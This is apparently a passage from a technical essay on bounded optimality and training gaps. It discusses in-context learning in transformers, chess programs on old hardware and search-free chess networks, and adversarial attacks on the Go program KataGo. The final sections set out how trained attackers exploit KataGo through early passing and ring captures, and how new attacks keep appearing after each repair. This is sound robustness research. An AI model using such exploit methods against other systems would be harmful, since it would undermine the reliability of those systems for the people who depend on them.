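As with the earlier human cases, a good fit doesn't show that the 32 people had the best programs their brains could run. The networks are also only the best found in training at each length. Binz and Schulz also compared networks of different description lengths with people whose mental resources differed. In a card-gambling task from a 1994 study, two options pay 100 points each time but lose 25 on average after penalties, and the other two pay 50 and gain 25 on average. People with damage to part of the front of the brain kept choosing the losing options. Networks with short descriptions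 did the same, apparently because the steady payments are easier to learn about than the irregular penalties.

The model did less well on age. Among 147 people aged 12 to 28, older participants used more deliberate exploration when they had more choices left. Longer descriptions had the same effect on the networks, but about half as large. Binz and Schulz suggested that people expect noisier rewards than the task provides, and retrained the networks with 50% more noise. This narrowed the difference but did not remove it. They also chose this assumption about the environment after seeing the mismatch, which is the practice Russell warned about.

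Meta-training makes such assumptions easy to vary. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) describes work by Lange and Sprekeler, who produced agents ranging from active learners to agents with a fixed response just by changing the environment and training again. A program that never learns can be the best one if there is too little time to benefit from learning.

### Two ideal predictors for the same urns

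The coins in the bag were effectively unlimited, so remembering individual ones would not have helped. A network that trains repeatedly on a limited set of tasks can do better by memorizing them. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) examines when transformers do this.

In the simplest setting, each task is an urn with balls of *K* colors. The experimenter creates *D* urns at random, with every mix of colors equally likely, and uses only these in training. Each training sequence consists of balls drawn with replacement from one urn. The transformer predicts each ball from the ones before it, without being told which urn they came from.

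There are two Bayes-optimal predictors here, for different task environments. The memorizing predictor is best if every future sequence will come from one of the *D* training urns. Let *w*<sub>d,k</sub> be the share of color *k* in urn *d*, and *n*<sub>j</sub> the number of balls of color *j* drawn so far. The predictor works out how probable each urn is, then averages their contents:

$$P_M(k)=\sum_{d=1}^{D}\gamma_d\,w_{d,k},\qquad \gamma_d=\frac{\prod_j w_{d,j}^{\,n_j}}{\sum_{e=1}^{D}\prod_j w_{e,j}^{\,n_j}}$$

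The generalizing predictor is best if future sequences will come from new urns created in the same way. As Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, set out, after *t* balls it is the add-one rule

$$P_G(k)=\frac{n_k+1}{t+K}$$

which for two colors is the coin formula again.

Suppose there are two training urns of red and blue balls, one 80% red and the other 20% red. The next draws are red, red, blue. The probability of this sequence is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 from the 80% urn and 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032 from the 20% urn. The odds are four to one in favor of the 80% urn, so the memorizing predictor puts the probability that the next ball is red at 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The generalizing predictor puts it at (2 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.6.

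| Balls drawn so far | Chance of red, memorizing | Chance of red, generalizing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 red, 1 blue | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 8 red, 2 blue | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 60 red, 40 blue | 0.80 | 0.60 |

After eight reds and two blues, the memorizing predictor assigns almost all its probability to the 80% urn, and its answer is exact if the balls came from a training urn. The last row shows the draws expected from a new urn with 60% red balls. The memorizing predictor still gives 80%, because it assigns probability to only two urns, and more draws from the new urn will not correct it.

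Wurgaft and colleagues used two other settings. In linear regression, each task is a hidden set of coefficients *w*, and the transformer sees pairs of inputs and noisy outputs. The memorizing predictor averages the *D* training sets of coefficients, giving more weight to those that fit the pairs better. The generalizing predictor is ridge regression, a standard formula that estimates new coefficients from the pairs:

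$$\hat w_G=(X^{\top}X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^{\top}y$$

where *X* holds the inputs, *y* the outputs, and σ² is the variance of the noise. In classification, the transformer has to label a noisy item. The memorizing predictor compares it with items stored in training, and the generalizing predictor compares it with labeled items earlier in the same sequence.

### What the transformers did

Wurgaft and colleagues varied *D* from 4 to 4,096 and usually trained for 100,000 steps. At intervals, they measured whether the transformer's predictions were closer to those of the memorizing predictor or the generalizing one.

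The transformers trained on few tasks soon memorized them, while those trained on many behaved like the generalizing predictor throughout training. With an intermediate number of tasks, the transformers generalized at first and memorized later, so their predictions for new tasks improved and then got worse. Researchers call this transient generalization. Wider networks memorized more.

In 2026, other groups found similar effects of task diversity in models simple enough to analyze mathematically. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), the loss on test data rose during training with 10 tasks and fell steadily with 100. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) compares two kinds of learner and finds that both do better on new tasks as the number of training tasks increases. However, one of them, a kernel learner, also becomes less accurate on the training tasks,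 while the other mostly improves.

### Trading loss against complexity

If memorizing gives a lower loss on the training tasks, why would a network trained on them generalize first? Wurgaft and colleagues explain it as a trade-off between how well a predictor fits the data and how complicated it is. They treat training as a Bayesian comparison of the two predictors. The logarithm of the odds in favor of memorizing, after *N* training steps on *D* tasks, is

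$$\eta(N,D)=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\big[L_G(D)-L_M(D)\big]-\ln 2\,\big[K_M(D)^{\beta}-K_G^{\beta}\big]$$

*L*<sub>M</sub> and *L*<sub>G</sub> are the average losses of the memorizing and generalizing predictors on the training tasks. *K*<sub>M</sub> and *K*<sub>G</sub> are their complexities, which the researchers estimated by compressing each predictor's code and stored data and counting the bits. The left-hand term grows with training. The right-hand term is a penalty on memorizing that stays constant during training but is larger when there are more tasks, since the memorizing predictor has to store them all. The transformer's predictions should then be a mixture of the two predictors' outputs, with a weight of 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−η</sup>) on the memorizing one.

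In the example with two urns, the memorizing predictor gives a particular sequence of eight reds and two blues a probability of 0.00336, and the generalizing predictor gives it 0.00202. Each such sequence adds the natural logarithm of their ratio, 0.51, to the log evidence for the memorizing predictor. Suppose that predictor takes 50 more bits to describe, which counts against it by 50 × ln 2, or 34.7. With β = 1, and if every sequence counts in full, the memorizing predictor is favored after 69 sequences. If the evidence grows only with the square root of the number of sequences (α = 0.5), it is favored after about 4,700.

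The three adjustable numbers are α, which sets how slowly evidence builds up, β, which sets how strongly the network avoids complexity, and γ, which scales the evidence. For each combination of network width, sequence length and task size, the researchers fitted them to 80% of the conditions in 11 training runs and tested them on the rest. Across 72 combinations, the model explained 97% of the variance in the regression predictions on average, matched 92% of the classifications, and had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the urn predictions.

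The model also predicted that the time before memorization takes over grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks, and the experimental results matched this prediction. The model therefore does more than summarize the runs used to fit it.

However, the fit has weak points. In three of the classification conditions, the compression method did not reflect how readily the transformers memorized, so the researchers multiplied the generalizing predictor's complexity by five. With a constant learning rate (the size of each change to the weights), some networks stopped partway to the memorizing predictor, although the theory implies they should eventually reach it.

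Cagnetta and Christensen raise the more basic objection that the framework is phenomenological, meaning it describes the pattern without deriving it from the data. In the same urn setting, they calculate, without fitting anything, when each predictor should appear. The add-one rule is nearly a linear function of the color counts, so the amount of data a network needs to learn it doesn't depend on the number of urns. To learn the memorizing predictor, the network needs enough data to learn what is in every urn. Their trained transformers followed the predicted timing closely.

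### A sensible learner with an inferior program

Wurgaft and colleagues call the transformers' learning rational, but this doesn't make the finished policy bounded-optimal. Cagnetta and Christensen show why by calculating the predictions of an ideal learner that knows how the urns were created but not what is in them, and that makes the best possible use of its training sequences. Before it has seen any sequences, its best prediction is exactly the add-one rule, since the urn in front of it could have any contents. As it sees more, it moves towards the memorizing predictor. A perfectly rational learner would therefore also generalize first.

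Even this learner has a worse program than the best one for the training urns. After *S* sequences of *T* balls, its average excess loss per ball is approximately

$$\frac{D(K-1)}{2ST}$$

With 512 urns, 32 colors and 128 balls per sequence, the excess is 62/*S* nats, so reducing it to 0.01 takes 6,200 sequences. Any network that could store the urns and learned from the same sequences has a training gap of at least this size, on average. A gap of this size does not mean anyone made a mistake, because the data did not contain the missing information.

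Where a transformer first generalizes and later memorizes, no calculation is needed to show that it had a training gap on the training urns, because the later weights are a better program for the same machine. The verdict reverses if the score comes from new urns:

| | Scored on the training urns | Scored on new urns |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier weights (generalizing) | Training gap | Close to the best program |
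| Later weights (memorizing) | Close to the best program | Training gap |

Some researchers had called the generalizing predictor non-Bayesian because it isn't optimal for the training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that whether it is Bayesian depends on the assumptions. Judging the finished policy depends on which task environment we assume. If the designer wants a system that handles new urns, the later weights are worse than the earlier ones, even though they come from more training on the same data and the learning was rational throughout.

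A policy can also be bounded-optimal even if no rational learning produced it. A trainer who picked weights at random and happened to get the memorizing predictor would have the best program for the training urns.

It is also doubtful how rationally the transformers learned. To observe the change to memorization with 512 urns and eight colors, Wurgaft and colleagues trained a transformer for ten million steps, each with 64 new sequences of 128 balls. By the formula above, the ideal learner would be within 0.001 nats of the memorizing predictor after about 14,000 sequences, which the transformer had received by step 220. This figure is rough, because the formula is accurate only for large amounts of data, but no reasonable correction would turn hundreds of steps into millions. Nearly all the delay was therefore due to optimization error, not a shortage of data.

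The three-parameter model accounts for this delay through α, which is treated as one of the network's limits and fitted to its behavior. The learning is then rational for a learner that extracts less and less from each new sequence. A very inefficient learner could pass this test if its inefficiency followed a regular curve.

Judging the training procedure by bounded optimality would require comparing it with other procedures that use the same resources. Wurgaft and colleagues made one such comparison. Gradually lowering the learning rate brought some networks closer to the memorizing predictor than a constant rate did, so in those cases the constant rate was not the best procedure available for the training tasks. But in one regression experiment, the improvement appeared when the learning rate took 500 steps to reach its full value at the start of training, and not when it took 5,000.

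### When the network has no room to memorize

A transformer may fail to memorize its training tasks because it needs more training or because it cannot store them. Bounded optimality would justify generalizing instead of giving the exact Bayesian answer for the training tasks only if the transformer cannot store them. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) found evidence of both causes in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*.

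One study trained two-layer transformers on Markov chains, in which the probability of each state depends on the state before it. A network could memorize the training chains or estimate the probabilities from the sequence it was given. Its behavior changed at two thresholds as the number of training chains increased. Below the lower threshold, it memorized without first generalizing accurately. Between the two, it generalized well and then memorized. Above the upper threshold, it seemed to generalize indefinitely.

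The lower threshold depends on which of two circuits in the network forms faster, because that circuit takes over. This is a fact about training, so it doesn't justify calling the network's policy boundedly optimal. The upper threshold seems to come from a limit on what the network can store and retrieve. As the number of chains approached it, the generalizing stage lasted longer, roughly quadrupling in length each time the distance to the threshold halved. Above it, the network did not seem able to store any of the chains reliably.

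Wurgaft and colleagues expect a different result. In their regression runs with many tasks, the transformers were still moving closer to the memorizing predictor when training stopped, and they think all of the transformers would probably match it eventually. The two groups used different tasks and networks, so each could be right about its own.

The case for a license above the upper threshold is good but incomplete. Gibson and colleagues' evidence comes from trained networks and a simplified model of the memorizing circuit. A better choice of weights might store more chains, just as better-designed adders needed fewer parameters. The license also depends on the shape reading. On the chip reading, a network that can't memorize the chains still has a training gap, because a ten-state chain has only 90 independent probabilities and a processor could store a thousand such chains exactly in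 less than half a megabyte.

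## Chess programs: old computers and networks that do not search

Nobody knows the best chess program for Russell and Subramanian's eight-megabyte computer, but later programs give some idea of how good it must be. If a newer program runs on an old machine and beats every chess program people used on it at the time, those earlier programs were not bounded-optimal.

### A modern program at 1990s speed

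In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) estimated how well Stockfish 8, a leading chess program from 2016, would play on old computers. Stockfish searches possible sequences of moves and evaluates the positions they lead to. A slower computer evaluates fewer positions in the same time, so a modern computer can imitate an old one by stopping the search early. Hippke ran 10,000 matches between Stockfish, slower versions of it and a series of older programs. He then used processor benchmarks to work out which computers would have evaluated each number of positions.

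Chess players measure strength in Elo points. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64% against them, and one rated 400 points above should score about 91%. At full speed, Stockfish 8 was rated about 3400. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, was rated about 2850 when IBM's Deep Blue beat him in 1997. Deep Blue was a supercomputer with 30 processors and 480 special chess chips. Hippke estimated that Stockfish 8 would have reached Kasparov's rating on a 100 MHz 486, a desktop processor from 1994.

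He repeated the work a year later in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), using measurements of how many positions Stockfish examines per second on real processors. Starting from a version that examined 17.5 million positions per move, he halved the number again and again and played each version against the next. Some of the resulting ratings were:

| Positions per move | Estimated rating | Points lost in the latest halving |
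|---|---|---|
| 17,476,000 | 3302 | |
| 8,738,000 | 3288 | 14 |
| 1,092,000 | 3205 | 35 |
| 136,500 | 2977 | 53 |
| 68,300 | 2802 | 175 |
| 17,100 | 2439 | 277 |
| 4,300 | 1903 | 335 |

Hippke revised his estimate of when a home computer could have matched Kasparov from 1994 to 1997. Home computers actually reached that level in about 2006, with the programs of that time.

The new date may be too late. According to the same post, a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 examines 6,200 positions per second. In the 22.5 seconds per move that the ratings assume, it examines about 140,000, which is enough for a rating of about 2977. Hippke allows for an error of "a factor of a few" in matching speeds to years. The ratings of Kasparov and Stockfish also may not be on the same scale, because his comes from games against people and Stockfish's comes from games against other programs.

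### Why the result is a lower bound

The programs of the time can be compared directly with Stockfish 8, without reference to Kasparov. Hippke's *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) rates Rebel 6.0, from one of the strongest series of programs of the period, at 2415 on a 90 MHz Pentium. If Stockfish 8 reaches 2977 on a slightly slower Pentium, Rebel's training gap was at least 560 points, and Stockfish would score about 96% against it. These figures are rough because the two ratings may not be on quite the same scale.

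The gap could be much larger, because the best program for the Pentium is at least as good as Stockfish and could be much better, since nobody designed Stockfish for a Pentium. Hippke thinks that running Stockfish unchanged wastes some of an old machine's speed, and that nobody tunes it to play well with so few positions. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Paul Christiano proposed testing old and new programs on both old and new hardware, because a program that is excellent on one machine may be a poor choice for another. For example, Leela Chess Zero, a program built around a large neural network, needs about twice as much computation as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3000 on a 200 MHz Pentium.

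A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of the first post objected that the experiment gives no upper bound on the gap. No one has proved that a very old computer couldn't play perfect chess.

Memory is a more practical problem. Hippke gave Stockfish 1 gigabyte, which is 128 times as much as Russell and Subramanian's computer has. Strictly, that computer can't run a program that uses a gigabyte, so the result doesn't apply to it directly. Hippke estimated that correcting for memory would shorten Stockfish's lead by less than a year, and later wrote that memory changes its rating by only a few points. He may be right, but he didn't run the program on a real 486 or with 8 megabytes.

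The programmers of the 1990s also don't deserve all the blame for the gap, because they couldn't test changes by playing thousands of quick games on modern computers, as Stockfish's developers do. If we judge the process that produced a program, as in the discussion of training resources above, these programmers may have done well with what they had.

Programs have kept improving since. Hippke found that Stockfish 3, from 2013, needs about 32 times as much computation to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. A good home computer became only about eight times faster over those years. He tested only games of 30 seconds or less, but one of the best programs of 2013 also seems to have had a substantial training gap.

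### A network that picks moves without searching

Chess also shows how far amortized decision-making can replace search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. At 0.05 seconds per move, the 15.3 billion estimates took about 24 years of computing time, spread over many processors. They trained transformers to predict these estimates. To choose a move, the network rates each legal move in a separate pass and plays the one it rates highest.

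The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a rating of 2895, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level, in fast games against people on Lichess. Against other programs there, it reached only 2299. Possible reasons for the gap are that people resign lost games that programs would play on, that the two groups' ratings are not comparable, and that programs are better at punishing mistakes. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the word "grandmaster" for such networks because nobody has tested them in slow games. The only result they know of outside online play is a Leela network's 5–0 win over a player rated about 2100, reported in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026).

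Ruoss and colleagues also held a tournament between programs and measured how long each took to move:

| Program | Time per move | Tournament rating |
|---|---|---|
| Leela, one pass | 4 ms | 2292 |
| Transformer with 270 million parameters | 57 ms | 2299 |
| Leela, 400 steps of search | 116 ms | 2858 |
| Stockfish, 50 ms on each legal move | 1,525 ms | 2711 |
| Stockfish, 1.5 s to divide as it likes | 1,501 ms | 2935 |

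On the chip reading, the transformer is not the best program at any of these speeds. Leela's network is about as strong in a thirteenth of the time, and with about twice the transformer's time, Leela can search and gain over 550 points. This isn't a criticism of Ruoss and colleagues' experiment, because they weren't trying to build a fast chess program and Leela also sees the game's earlier positions. With nearly the same total time, Stockfish is 224 points stronger when it can spend more of that time on promising moves instead of dividing it equally among all moves.

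### The positions it handles badly

The transformer has several weaknesses, with different causes.

A chess game is drawn if the same position occurs three times, but the network sees only the current position. No choice of weights could give it information about earlier positions, so on the shape reading its failure to detect repetitions is a licensed departure. On the chip reading the failure is part of the training gap, since any computer can keep a list of positions. Ruoss and colleagues added a check outside the network for moves that would cause an immediate draw.

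The network also has trouble finishing games that it is winning. When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it outputs the number of moves to mate instead of a score, and the researchers recorded all of these as a 100% chance of winning. The network was therefore not trained to prefer mate in three to mate in five, and may switch between plans until it makes a mistake. The training labels cause this problem, and better labels might have produced better weights for the same network. To work around it, the researchers used Stockfish to choose the move when the network's top five moves all looked almost certain to win, so the network did not achieve its rating entirely without search.

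When the network loses to another program, the cause is usually a single tactical mistake. In one game it captured a pawn with its bishop and lost a piece to a simple pawn move. These mistakes are harder to classify. The network does the same amount of computation for each move it considers, so it can't do extra computation for a suspicious capture, but other weights might still have avoided this mistake.

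The rating of a smaller version, with 9 million parameters, dropped from 2054 to 1539 in Fischer random chess, where the pieces start in a shuffled order. This counts against the network only if the task environment includes both games. In that case, some of the drop may be due to the training data, which came from ordinary games.

### Better networks, and better weights for the same network

Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, built a network of 243 million parameters that reached a rating of 2347, compared with 2299 for Ruoss and colleagues' network on the same scale. It solved the same share of puzzles with about a thirtieth of the computation. Most of the saving comes from choosing a move in one pass instead of rating some 20 legal moves separately. The network is also better suited to a chessboard, where the distance between two squares is a poor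 guide to how they affect each other, since a bishop can connect opposite corners. Whether it counts as a better program for the same machine depends on whether "machine" means the chip or the network's shape, because the chip is the same but the shape is different.

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version that added more than 100 points to Leela's rating and helped it beat Stockfish in major tournaments. These gains were for play with search, and the strongest programs still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites a rating list for April 2026 on which Stockfish had 3652 points and Leela had 3444.

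Miłosz and colleagues provide more direct evidence of a training gap on the shape reading. They started with Leela's released Chessformer network, the strongest that plays without search. Its developers had trained it to predict which moves a searching program would spend its time on. Those moves differ slightly from the best moves for a player who can't search, and such a player also gets into different positions. Miłosz and colleagues therefore had the network play against itself without searching and adjusted its weights according to the results. After about 2,000 training steps, the share of puzzles it solved rose from 93.9% to 94.9% on a set of 100,000, and from 77% to 81% on checkmates in four moves.

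Since the network's architecture did not change, the old weights had a training gap on these puzzles. The evidence of a gap in actual games is much weaker, because the new weights played about as well as the old ones or slightly better. When Miłosz and colleagues trained the network only on puzzles as a control, it made the largest gains on puzzles but lost about 260 points of playing strength, so anyone judging it by puzzles alone would have wrongly concluded that it had become a better chess player.

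### Look-ahead inside a single pass

A network that chooses in one pass may still do something like search inside that pass. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for this in a Leela network with 109 million parameters. They selected 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved but a weaker network didn't. In one of them, White moves a knight, Black's pawn takes it, and White checkmates with a rook. They wanted to know whether the network represents the rook move while choosing the knight move.

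Leela's network stores separate numbers for each square of the board. Jenner and colleagues made a small change to each position that greatly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then copied the numbers for one square from the changed position into a run on the original. Copying the square where the third move would land reduced the odds of the right first move enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. Copying whichever of 61 other squares had the largest effect would, on average, have taken it down only to about 37%.

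They also found a component that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Removing one of its numbers, out of about 1.5 million of the same type in the network, substantially weakened the network's preference for the right move in over a tenth of the puzzles. A simple model given Leela's internal numbers predicted where the third move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same method on a network with random weights.

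These results are good evidence that Leela looks ahead in difficult positions, but Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles where it was most likely to do so. They also tested only one line of play, whereas a full search would compare several. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reported evidence that Leela considers alternative lines and processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead, although this varied greatly between positions.

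The distinction between amortizing and searching is therefore less clear than it looks from outside. But the network's fixed number of layers limits how much it can look ahead in one pass, whereas Stockfish can keep searching until its time runs out.

On some puzzles, the network finds the right move but outputs a different one. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines whether look-ahead failed on these puzzles or something else overrode it. Miłosz and colleagues summarize the finding as a preference in the last layer for safer moves, and report that counteracting this preference restored most of the winning moves.

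The preference might be justified rather than a training fault. A player who can't check a sacrifice may do better on average by distrusting it, even if this means missing some wins. Puzzles are a misleading test because every puzzle has a winning move, while most positions in real games have no winning sacrifice. The network trained only on puzzles lost 260 points, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

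### Trading training for search

A designer can reach a given playing strength by training the network more or letting it search more. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this trade-off on small boards of Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. Programs with more training needed less search to reach the same rating, and multiplying the training by a given factor reduced the required search by a roughly constant factor.

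We can use such a rate to find the cheapest mixture. Let *T* be the computation used in training, *S* the computation used per move, and *N* the number of moves the program will ever play. If a given strength requires *S* = *c*/*T*<sup>a</sup>, where *c* and *a* are constants, the total cost is

$$T+NS=T+\frac{Nc}{T^{a}}$$

which is lowest when *T* = *aNS*. If *a* is 1, the designer should spend as much on training as on all the moves the program will ever play.

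Suppose a million units of training with 1 unit of search per move gives the same strength as 100,000 units of training with 10 units of search per move. Over 10,000 moves, the heavily trained version uses 1,010,000 units in total and the other uses 200,000. Over a million moves, the totals are 2,000,000 and 10,100,000, so heavy use favors training over search.

Preparing a network to play without search can take a lot of computation. Ruoss and colleagues' network saves about 1.5 seconds per move compared with the version of Stockfish that labeled its data, so it would have to play more than 500 million moves to save as much time as the labeling took. This estimate leaves out the computation used for training and any differences in hardware, and it assumes the network plays as well as Stockfish, which it doesn't.

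If the resources used in training don't count, as in the original definition of bounded optimality, the best mix of network and search depends on the thinking time. The 6.3-million-parameter network (2026) in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* had a rating of 1658 without search and 3251 with 100,000 searches per move. A small network can be excellent when there is time for that much search, but a larger or better-trained one would be a better choice if there were time for only one pass.

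In Hippke's table, doubling the number of positions searched adds 335 points at the slow end but only 14 at the fast end, where a better way of evaluating positions may be worth more than extra speed. The gain per doubling measured at one thinking time may therefore be wrong for another.

### Language models of a fixed size

Language models have also improved without getting larger. Xiao and colleagues (2025) measure this with capability density in *Densing Law of LLMs*. They estimate how many parameters a model from a reference series would need to match a given model's test results, then divide by the given model's actual number of parameters. An 8-billion-parameter model that does as well as a 16-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2. They found that the highest density among openly released models had grown exponentially.

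If two models have the same architecture and use the same computation per answer, but the newer one performs better on the tasks that matter, the older one had a training gap at least as large as the difference in performance. As with Stockfish on a Pentium, this comparison sets no upper bound on the gap.

Usually, other differences complicate the comparison. Two models with the same number of parameters may have different layouts, which makes them different machines on the shape reading. One may write out much longer reasoning before it answers, which uses more computation. Developers may also have trained the newer model on material close to the test questions, so its results could improve even if it became no better, or worse, at other work. The chess network trained only on puzzles had this problem.

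Comparisons between models with different purposes are harder still. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues trained a 5-million-parameter network that predicts people's chess moves with 55.4% accuracy. They list the language model GPT-3.5 at 53.7%, with 175 billion parameters. The smaller network is slightly more accurate with 1/35,000 as many parameters, but GPT-3.5's weights are also used for many other tasks.

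## A superhuman Go program with a repeatable weakness

Researchers have searched for Go positions that a particular program would misjudge, something the chess tests above did not attempt. They found a way to beat programs far stronger than any human by luring them into a mistake that an amateur would avoid.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A player captures a group of connected stones by filling every empty point next to it, so much of the game depends on judging which groups are safe.

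### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo, an open-source program by David Wu, combines amortized decision-making with search. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. The program then builds a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time, and uses both outputs to decide which line to extend. Go programmers measure search in visits, and more visits per move mean a larger tree.

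KataGo trains its network by playing against itself. The network learns to predict the moves the search chose and who won. The search usually improves on the network's first guess, so learning from it makes the network better, and a better network improves the search. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimated that the KataGo of that year was about as good as a top-100 European player with no search, and much better than any human with 4,096 visits per move.

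### An opponent trained to beat it

Wang and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. Its network started with random weights and learned from games against a fixed copy of KataGo. When its search reached KataGo's turn, it used KataGo's network to predict the reply. The attacker could run that network on any position but had no access to the weights. An untrained program would learn little from playing KataGo at full strength, so the attacker started against early versions and moved to stronger ones as it improved.

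A game of Go ends when both sides pass, and under the rules KataGo was using, a player gets no points for territory with enemy stones still in it. The first attacker exploited this by leaving stray stones in KataGo's territory and inducing it to pass too early. The attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. After Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, it lost all of its next 1,000 games.

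They repeated the training against KataGo with this rule, and the new attacker used a different method. It builds a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group first, but it misjudges the danger. It typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

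The attacker used 600 visits per move. Its results against KataGo, without the passing rule, were:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games won by the attacker | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

More search helps, but slowly, and ten million visits take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. With only 50 games at each of the two highest search levels, the difference between 82% and 72% could be due to chance.

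The attacker is a poor Go player, and amateurs beat it. It also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other strong programs it had never trained on.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the attacker's games and learned to use the same method without a computer's help. He won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving it a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat practically anyone. These wins count against any general claim that nobody could exploit a much more capable agent.

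### How the verdict depends on the opponents

Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited these weaknesses before they did. The blind spot therefore loses KataGo almost no games against ordinary opponents. Weights that handled rings correctly but played slightly worse elsewhere would be a worse program for that task environment, so bounded optimality could permit the blind spot.

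*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) provides figures for such a comparison. They retrained the 2022 network over nine rounds without changing its shape. In each round, the network played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, and then the attacker trained against the improved network. With 4,096 visits, the final network lost 66% of its games against the original one. It lost only a low single-digit percentage against the attackers it had trained on.

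Suppose a share *q* of opponents are the original attacker and the rest are copies of the original KataGo. The original network wins half its games against the copies and 3% against the attacker. The retrained network wins 34% against the copies and, let us assume, 97% against the attacker. Their average scores are

$$V_{\text{original}}=0.50(1-q)+0.03q,\qquad V_{\text{retrained}}=0.34(1-q)+0.97q$$

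| Share of attackers | Original network | Retrained network | Known training gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | 34.0% | Retrained: at least 16 points |
| 5% | 47.7% | 37.2% | Retrained: at least 10.5 points |
| 14.5% | 43.2% | 43.1% | Almost none for either |
| 50% | 26.5% | 65.5% | Original: at least 39 points |

In the last column, the two networks count as programs for the same machine because they have the same shape. The verdict changes when about one in seven opponents is an attacker.

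That threshold depends on who the ordinary opponents are. Tseng and colleagues rate the retrained network at 5017 Elo points, 107 below the original. The highest human rating in history was 3877. By the Elo formula, the original would beat a player of that rating 99.92% of the time and the retrained network 99.86%. So if the ordinary opponents are all people, the retrained network is better once about one opponent in 1,500 is an attacker. Elo estimates are rough over such large differences, but the threshold is clearly far lower than one in seven.

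It is unclear whether the network had to lose those 107 points. Handling rings might leave it less capacity for the rest of the game, which would be a limit of the hardware. But Tseng and colleagues switched off several of KataGo's usual training features for simplicity, and better training might have avoided the loss. Go itself doesn't force this trade-off, because nobody could exploit a perfect player.

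### Repairs and new attacks

The first of the nine rounds shows that a repair can take little compute. The network's results against the original attacker stopped improving after about 14 GPU-days (one GPU-day is one graphics processor running for one day), compared with about 21,700 for KataGo's original training. Only the weights had changed, so in a task environment with enough such attackers, the original weakness was part of the training gap.

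Tseng and colleagues tested two other defenses. The first was Wu's own repair, in which KataGo, from December 2022, started a small fraction of its training games, at first 0.08%, from hand-picked positions with rings. For the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer. Each layer of a convolutional network combines information from neighboring points, so information about a large ring has to pass through many layers, whereas a transformer can connect distant points directly.

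All three defenses worked well against the original attacker. The researchers then trained a new attacker against each one:

| Defense | Lost to the original attacker | Lost to a new attacker, at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked positions (December 2023 network) | 0% | 27% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Low single digits | 42% |
| Transformer | 2.5% (at 512 visits) | 78% |

These new attackers all used rings, with differences in size and shape that hardly matter to a human defender.

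Another attacker found an unrelated weakness in the December 2023 network. Go has a rule against repeating an earlier board position. The rule almost never affects the right move, so a program loses next to nothing against ordinary opponents by ignoring it. The attacker set up a position where the rule did matter, and KataGo gave away two stones that it couldn't win back. This attack won 91% of games at 512 visits but failed against much deeper searches, because the mistake becomes visible after two or three moves. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer reported that the network gives the same outputs in these positions whichever version of the rule applies. He suggested that it had overgeneralized from the many similar positions where the rule makes no difference.

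Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. By May 2024, a network of the same shape lost none of 200 games to the two-stone attack at 512 visits. Its losses to the December network's ring attacker fell from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits. It was also slightly stronger in ordinary play. The December network therefore had a training gap for any mixture of ordinary opponents and these two attackers, whatever the value of *q*. The repair may still have taken a lot of compute, because the May network had also received about 8,000 more GPU-days of general training.

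Tseng and colleagues then trained yet another ring attacker, which beat the May network in 56% of games at 65,536 visits.

### Training or hardware?

Each successful repair shows that training caused that particular failure. But someone has found a new attack after every repair, perhaps because training covered too few kinds of rings, or because no weights for a network of this shape can handle them all. As with the small adders, more failures can't settle which explanation is right, and nobody has found weights that resist every attack or proved that none exist.

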